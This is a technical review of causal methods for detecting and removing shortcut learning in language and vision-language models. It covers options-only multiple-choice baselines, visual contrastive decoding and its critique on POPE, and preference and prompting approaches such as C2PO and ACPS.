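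More branches can help if each learns a different shortcut. On SQuAD, removing the CVC branch whose input omits nouns and names lowers F1 from 56.3 to 52.6 on AddSent, but only from 51.5 to 50.8 on AddVerb. Removing the branch whose input omits verbs lowers F1 more on AddVerb than on AddSent. Yu and colleagues recommend the weighted loss when researchers don't know in advance how strong each shortcut is, although on MCTest even that did worse than leaving out the weak branch.

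### Approaches that don't list the shortcuts

Front-door adjustment avoids a separate branch for each path. It estimates an input's effect on an outcome through a mediator, even if an unobserved confounder affects both the input and the outcome. *Causal Walk* (2024) applies it to multi-hop fact verification, where a model checks a claim against several pieces of evidence, and criticises earlier causal methods for treating this mainly as a single-hop task. The adjustment requires the mediator to carry the input's whole effect, so it doesn't fit the CVC and CF-VQA graphs, which have direct arrows to the answer. Researchers who use it have to model the shortcut as a confounder instead.

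*CausalBridgeQA* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for multi-hop questions, extracts causal relationships from the text, turns them into questions about causes, and passes these to the question-answering system. The relationships are between things described in the paragraphs, such as a flood and the closure of a bridge, rather than between a model's inputs and output. The method also has a "knowledge compensation" mechanism for questions that are difficult for the system or that it often gets wrong. The abstract reports that experiments on three datasets support the method, but does not mention muting inputs or subtracting a direct effect.

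Higher Education Press' announcement, *Bridging logical gaps*, makes the method sound closer to counterfactual debiasing. It describes a "bidirectional causal intervention mechanism" that removes biases from the supporting facts, and reports that the method identifies those facts better on HotpotQA. The paper's abstract doesn't mention such a mechanism. Extracting causes could help with questions about why something happened, but many multi-hop questions connect facts through a shared person or place. Answering the question about Devorah Adler requires knowing that she worked for Obama, and neither that fact nor his time in the Senate caused the other.

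## Muting inputs in large language and multimodal models

CVC and CF-VQA need branches that researchers train for a particular dataset. A large language model, or a multimodal model that also accepts pictures, is a single pretrained network that generates text. It has no shortcut branch, and outsiders rarely know exactly what was in its training data. To estimate how much part of the input contributes to the answer, researchers have to run the network twice, once with the whole input and once with that part missing or distorted.

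A large language or multimodal model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score that depends on the input and the text it has written so far. An effect on the answer is therefore an effect on a series of predictions, unless the answer is a single letter or word.

A chat model can also detect that part of its input is missing, which BERT and the VQA networks had no way to report. It may decline to answer or try to infer the missing part, so the result of muting depends partly on the instructions.

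### Answering from the options alone

Early partial-input baselines had to learn a dataset's patterns from thousands of examples with part of the input removed. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that language models don't need this training. They gave four open models 5 to 25 solved examples containing only the answer options, followed by the options for a new question. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short text continues). In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer.

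Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve newer models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level Super GPQA. These models also scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The table shows options-only accuracy for five of the models, where guessing would give about 25%.

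| Model | ARC, direct answer (%) | ARC, after reasoning (%) | MMLU, direct answer (%) | MMLU, after reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

When models saw only the answer options, writing out reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When they also saw the question, it helped in 27 (the paper also gives this figure as 25). Reasoning therefore doesn't mainly help models do without the question. On Super GPQA, a few models that answered directly did about as well without the question as with it, and reasoning widened the gap between the two conditions.

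The results depend somewhat on the prompts, which told the models to use any strategy necessary. With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53.5% to 49.1% on ARC after reasoning. Balepur and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer.

The most recent evidence comes from *From Small to Large* (2026), which gave twelve current models only the four options of each medical exam question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest model recovered about 25% of the questions, and models with higher multiple-choice accuracy generally recovered more. By contrast, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found no options-only advantage on the four-choice part of LEXam, a collection of law exams, and attributes this to how the options are written rather than to the subject.

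### Cues and inferences

A high options-only score can come from a flaw in the options, a memorised test or a sensible inference about what the question must have been. In the 2024 study, the researchers tested for memorisation by keeping the question but making all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This rules out exact recall of the letter, but not a vaguer memory of which option goes with which question.

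LLaMA-2 was then prompted to write a question that fit the options and answer it. In 50 cases where it chose the correct option, 43 of its questions were answerable, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original. In the cases where it chose a wrong option, none of its questions had the original meaning.

In the 2025 study, one researcher classified the strategies in 180 of the reasoning texts that models wrote for ARC questions, and a second checked a sample of 20. Some models relied on shallow cues. For example, one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, compared the options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer.

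This is good evidence that inference is often involved, but a written explanation doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked that GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the explanation more than 90% of the time. This shows that the explanation supports the answer, but so would a justification that the model made up afterwards. Balepur and colleagues also don't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

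Changing the options is a more direct test. In one example, the question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. The cue was a flaw in the set of options, and making them all kitchen objects removed it.

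In the CVC graph, the cue and the inference would both be direct effects of the options, so subtraction would remove both. Results from *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, give a practical reason to separate them. Models score slightly lower on questions the toolkit flags as having shortcuts, but much higher on all questions they can answer from the options alone, many of which are presumably just easy.

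Most of the proposed remedies change the test and leave the model alone:

- *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) withholds the options and has another model compare the free-form answer with a reference. The rankings of several models change significantly as a result.
- *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, finds that multiple choice remains a good guide to performance if models reason only before they receive the options.
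- *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions about the same material, so that a model has to match questions to answers from one long list.

### Questions about pictures, without the picture

*MIRAGE* (2026) found that frontier multimodal models describe and reason about pictures they never received. Its mirage-score is a model's accuracy without the pictures divided by its accuracy with them. The score was above one half for every model and benchmark tested, which means that the pictures added less accuracy than the model had without them.

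This ratio gives credit for guessing. If a model gets 60% of two-option questions right with the pictures and 51% without them, the ratio is 0.85, although the model does hardly better than guessing without them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) therefore subtracts the guessing rate $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

In the invented example, $\rho$ is 0.1. For a multimodal model with 3 billion parameters, the uncorrected ratios are almost the same on the benchmarks BLINK (0.83) and MathVerse (0.85). The corrected ratios are 0.27 and 0.66, so the model relies on the pictures much more for BLINK than for MathVerse.

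Careful benchmark design can nearly eliminate tasks that a model can reliably pass without the picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, the tested model passed 67 tasks without the picture in at least one of three attempts, but only four in all three. Most of the 67 were therefore lucky guesses, often on questions with two possible answers. The wording of at least one question revealed its answer, by asking what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing.

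### Contrasting two runs during decoding

Running a model with and without the picture can also change what it writes. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to stop models from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. Their method, VCD, adds random noise to the picture $v$ to produce a distorted version $v'$, runs the model on both with the same question $q$, and combines the scores for each possible next token $y$:

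$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,s(y \mid v, q) - \alpha\,s(y \mid v', q)\big]$$

The method relies on a model falling back on usual answers when noise obscures the image. In one example, the picture shows a black banana. As the noise increases, the model assigns a lower probability to "black" and higher probabilities to "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the noisy run's scores from the original ones should therefore lower the scores of the usual colours and leave "black" as the answer.

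This resembles CF-VQA's rule, $h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(z_q, c, c)$, which subtracts what the question would contribute with the picture muted. The table compares the two part by part.

| Part | CF-VQA | VCD |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | Fused score of three trained branches | Score from one network |
| Source of the subtracted score | A branch trained on questions alone | The same network, with a noisy picture |
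| Joint reasoning in the subtracted score | Replaced by a constant | Still active, using the question and the noisy picture |
| Weight of the subtracted score relative to the full one | 1 | $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ |

Leng and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, so VCD ranks tokens by the full score minus half the noisy score. It subtracts nearly all of the noisy score only when $\alpha$ is very large. The factor $1+\alpha$ doesn't affect the ranking, but it sharpens the probabilities, which matters if the model samples its next token.

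The analogy with a direct effect fails mainly because the mediator is never muted. The network still combines the question with whatever information remains in the noisy image, so the subtracted score includes reasoning, grammar and the legitimate narrowing of possible answers as well as bias. Because penalising all of this could promote absurd words, Leng and colleagues allow only tokens whose probability in the full run is at least $\beta = 0.1$ times the highest. CF-VQA has no such constraint.

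Another difficulty is that distorting the picture mutes less of its information as the answer gets longer. Both runs continue from the same text, which the model wrote with the clear picture available. If that text already includes "The black banana lies next to", the noisy run gets the color from the text.

### Where the gains on POPE come from

Leng and colleagues report gains of up to 7.4 F1 points on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the correct answers are "yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that these gains are unrelated to hallucination. They ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B, one of the models Leng and colleagues used, on two parts of POPE, including the "adversarial" part, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

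| Method | COCO random, accuracy (%) | COCO random, "yes" answers (%) | GQA adversarial, accuracy (%) | GQA adversarial, "yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture only | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Noisy picture only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

With a noisy picture, the model answers "no" more often. That is reasonable when no chair is visible, but the noise was supposed to bring out hallucinations. Subtracting the noisy run therefore pushes the model towards "yes", which helps when it answers "yes" too rarely and hurts when it already does so too often.

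Suppose "yes" scores 0.4 below "no" with the clear picture and 1.5 below with the noisy one. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined difference is 2 × (−0.4) + 1.5 = 0.7 in favour of "yes", although "no" scored higher in both runs. SUM fusion in CF-VQA can reverse an answer in the same way.

We can work out from the table how many of the added "yes" answers were correct. On COCO random, VCD adds 7.2 points of "yes" answers and 1.5 points of accuracy, so about 4.4 of the 7.2 points are correct. On GQA adversarial, it adds 9.3 points of "yes" answers and loses 2.9 points of accuracy, so about 3.2 of the 9.3 are correct. The noisy run still reaches 71.5% accuracy on the adversarial questions, where knowing which objects usually occur together should help little. This suggests that much of the picture survives the noise.

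Yin and colleagues found that the plausibility constraint was a second source of VCD's gains. Leng and colleagues had compared VCD with a baseline that samples answers according to their probabilities. In one example, the model gives the correct "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so the baseline is wrong 8.8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the constraint removes every answer below 9.12%, a tenth of the top probability, so the model always says "no". Always taking the most probable answer would do the same without a second run of the model. When Yin and colleagues added only the constraint to random sampling, it accounted for nearly all of VCD's gain. Without sampling, instructing the model to answer "yes" if possible gave gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

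I find this convincing for LLaVA on POPE, but VCD doesn't always push a model towards "yes". *HALC* (2024) reports that on random POPE questions, VCD lowered MiniGPT-4's recall, the share of present objects for which it answers "yes", from 98% to 76%. I calculate from the published precision and recall that its overall share of "yes" answers fell from about 87% to 66%, while accuracy barely changed, from 61.00% to 60.33%. VCD seems to push a model away from whatever it answers when the picture is unclear. Whether that answer is a shortcut depends on the model and the question.

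Later methods distort different inputs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) alters the instruction instead of the picture, and criticises VCD for being sensitive to its settings. Yin and colleagues' criticism also covers instruction contrastive decoding. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses edited versions of a text, which are still complete inputs. It uses six open models for tasks such as classifying whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal.

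### Choosing a correction for each example

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, apply mediation analysis to multimodal models more explicitly. Their tasks are detecting sarcasm and rating sentiment in posts with a text and a picture. In the graph, the text and the picture each have a semantic part, which should determine the label, and a spurious part:

$$T \rightarrow T_{\text{sem}} \rightarrow Y, \quad T \rightarrow T_{\text{spur}} \rightarrow Y, \quad I \rightarrow I_{\text{sem}} \rightarrow Y, \quad I \rightarrow I_{\text{spur}} \rightarrow Y$$

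They call the effect they want to keep the natural direct effect, which is the effect that remains when the spurious parts stay at a baseline value. In CF-VQA, the direct effect is instead the part to remove. Both methods nevertheless start from a full prediction and subtract the prediction from a suspected shortcut.

What they mute is more specific than a whole input. A multimodal model finds the words that carry the meaning of the text and masks them, leaving only context. For the picture, they use the model's attention to find and alter the important regions. They then run the classifier three times: on the full post ($p_0$), on the leftover text without a picture ($p_t$), and on the altered picture without a text ($p_i$). The simplest version of the method subtracts the last two:

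$$\tilde p = p_0 - \alpha\,p_i - \beta\,p_t$$

Suppose a sincere post contains the word "weather", which often occurs in sarcastic training posts. The model assigns "sarcastic" a probability of 0.6 for the full post, 0.8 for the leftover text and 0.5 for the altered picture. With both weights at 0.5, "sarcastic" scores 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.25 = −0.05 and "not sarcastic" scores 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the correction changes the answer from "sarcastic" to "not sarcastic". The researchers choose the weights on validation data.

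The full method, MME-JD, chooses a correction for each post. It has three experts, which are separately trained copies of the model. One trains normally, and the other two also train on altered pictures or leftover texts, each with the wrong label, to discourage the model from relying on context. This target is too strong, because if the context gives no evidence about sarcasm, the right prediction is 50% for each label. Training on the wrong label instead teaches the model to avoid whichever label the context suggests.

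Wu and colleagues decide which experts a training post needs by comparing the probabilities of its correct label in the three runs, with a margin of 0.1. They mark the post for both corrections if both kinds of context give the label a lower probability than the full post does. But an ideal model might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 with the full post and 0.5 with either context alone. The rule would mark that post too, because it can't distinguish misleading context from insufficient context.

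At test time the correct label is unknown, so a trained classifier, the router, predicts which experts to use. MME-JD then adds their weighted predictions to the normal expert's. This final step is an ordinary ensemble of differently trained models and no longer involves the subtraction.

| Method | Sarcasm, Qwen2-VL (%) | Sarcasm, InternVL2.5 (%) | Sentiment, Qwen2-VL (%) | Sentiment, InternVL2.5 (%) |
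|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.74 | 85.76 | 69.79 | 71.02 |
| Earlier text-only correction | 87.55 | 85.96 | 71.02 | 71.08 |
| Subtraction at test time | 87.68 | 86.34 | 71.46 | 71.52 |
| One model trained with wrong labels on context | 88.13 | 86.26 | 70.79 | 71.52 |
| MME-JD | 88.42 | 86.84 | 72.08 | 71.86 |

MME-JD has the best accuracy in every column, beating fine-tuning by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The spread between runs is 0.2 to 1.0 points, so its lead over plain subtraction is often within the noise. On sentiment with Qwen2-VL, adding a router to plain subtraction gives 72.58%, slightly more than MME-JD. The results come from the datasets' own test sets, so they don't show how the models would perform if the misleading context changed.

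Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the router is the weak point. On the sarcasm test, it chose no correction for 2,233 of 2,409 posts, and it identified the right correction for only 57 of the 569 posts marked as needing one. If this router belongs to the Qwen2-VL system, the extra experts could affect only the 176 posts for which it chose a correction. To raise accuracy by 1.68 points, they would have to fix about 40 more predictions than they spoil, which seems a lot out of 176.

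A perfect router would give an accuracy of 92.40%, which the researchers take as the method's potential. This figure is too optimistic because the perfect router uses the categories from the comparison above, which depend on the correct label. A real router could not have this information about the answer.

### C2PO: preferring one line of reasoning to another

Some recent methods keep the causal description of shortcuts but do not subtract a muted run. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) builds on preference training, which teaches a model to make a better response more probable than a worse one. For each question $x$, GPT-4o writes a chain of reasoning $r^+$ that leads to the known correct answer. It then rewrites the chain as $r^-$, which reaches a wrong answer by relying on a named shortcut, such as word overlap or the assumption that doctors are men. The dataset has 15,388 triples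 $(x, r^+, r^-)$.

The model's score for a chain is its average log probability per token, multiplied by a constant. Let $\Delta$ be the score of $r^+$ minus the score of $r^-$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\big(-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\max(0,\; \delta - \Delta)^2$$

The first term resembles ordinary preference training and weakens once the model prefers the good chain. The second keeps pushing until the difference reaches a margin $\delta$. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, an invented margin of 3 and a current difference of 2, the first term pushes with strength 0.06 and the second with strength 1.

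CF-VQA compares the score of one answer under two inputs, while C2PO compares two responses to the same input. Feng and colleagues describe $r^-$ as the outcome of an intervention that activates the shortcut. But GPT-4o writes $r^-$ on request, so the response shows how a biased model might argue, not what the trained model would do if its shortcut were active. The method can therefore only suppress shortcuts that someone can describe.

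C2PO scores very well on HANS, the test of word overlap, but some of its training triples also come from HANS. On the part of HANS that Feng and colleagues use for testing, C2PO brings LLaMA-2-13B to 95.9%, compared with 86.1% for the best other preference method and 57.9% for DPO, the standard one. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it reaches 99.6%, though another method reaches 99.0%. The training and test examples differ but share the same pattern, so HANS no longer tests a shift that is absent from the training data. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, trained CVC only on MNLI before testing it on HANS.

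The same reservation applies to BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, where C2PO reaches 97.5% with LLaMA-2. The researchers use only the ambiguous questions, for which the right response is always that the answer can't be determined from the text, so a model could learn to give that response without learning when it is appropriate.

StereoSet and WinoBias are more informative tests of bias because they contributed no training triples. On StereoSet, C2PO beats the next best method by 3.2 points with LLaMA-2 but only ties with it on the DeepSeek model. On WinoBias, every method stays close to 50%, including C2PO at 49.6% and 50.1%. C2PO can also reduce general ability. Adding it to IPO, another preference method, on a smaller DeepSeek model lowered accuracy on MMLU from 51.6% to 46.8%, although it raised accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K from 69.1% to 76.4%.

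### Adaptive causal prompting

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, leave the model unchanged and treat the shortcut as a hidden confounder. In their graph, the query Q leads to written reasoning R, which leads to the answer A, while an unobserved variable U, such as a bias from pretraining, affects both Q and A. Front-door adjustment can then estimate the effect of the query through the reasoning:

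$$P(A \mid do(Q)) = \sum_r P(r \mid Q) \sum_{q'} P(A \mid r, q')\,P(q')$$

The inner sum averages over other queries $q'$ and so breaks the link that U creates between this query and its answer. For tasks that come with supporting documents, the researchers use a version that also conditions on those documents. A small classifier chooses between the two, which is the adaptive part. The procedure, ACPS, has four steps:

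1. Generate several short sketches of reasoning, with different amounts of randomness.
2. Group similar sketches and pick a typical one from each group.
3. For each typical sketch, add worked examples with similar reasoning to the prompt, and query the model several times.
4. Weight each group's answers by its share of the sketches, and choose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose two thirds of the sketches fall into one group, whose prompts give answer X 40% of the time and Y 60%. The other group always gives X. X then has the higher total, 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.6, although the larger group gives Y more often.

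Li and colleagues simplify the formula by holding the query fixed and dropping the sum over $q'$. Taken literally, this undoes the adjustment, because $\sum_r P(r \mid Q)\,P(A \mid r, Q)$ is just $P(A \mid Q)$, the probability of the answer with the bias included. The worked examples are meant to replace the missing average over queries, but a few similar examples are not guaranteed to do so, and in practice ACPS is a weighted vote with well-chosen examples.

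Li and colleagues also motivate their method by noting that a model may choose an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. The query would then affect the answer directly, whereas front-door adjustment assumes that it does so only through the written reasoning.

ACPS does well against other prompting methods. Its closest competitor, Causal Prompting, also uses front-door adjustment. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5-turbo, ACPS gets 61.31% of answers exactly right, compared with 57.05% for Causal Prompting and 40.54% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. On GSM8K, ACPS scores ten points higher than Causal Prompting with LLaMA-3.1 8B but 2.7 points lower with GPT-3.5-turbo. Removing the weights from the vote lowers ACPS's HotpotQA score to 55.87%.

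The robustness tests shuffle the pieces of evidence or replace one with unrelated text. Shuffling lowers the score of ACPS by only about one point and that of Causal Prompting by nearly six. Replacing a piece of evidence lowers ACPS to 37.68%, but this may remove a fact needed to answer the question, in which case the score should fall. Neither test checks whether a model can still answer with one of the two supporting paragraphs missing, so the results don't show that ACPS reduces shortcuts in multi-hop questions. All three models tested are small or old, and Li and colleagues leave tests on stronger models to future work.
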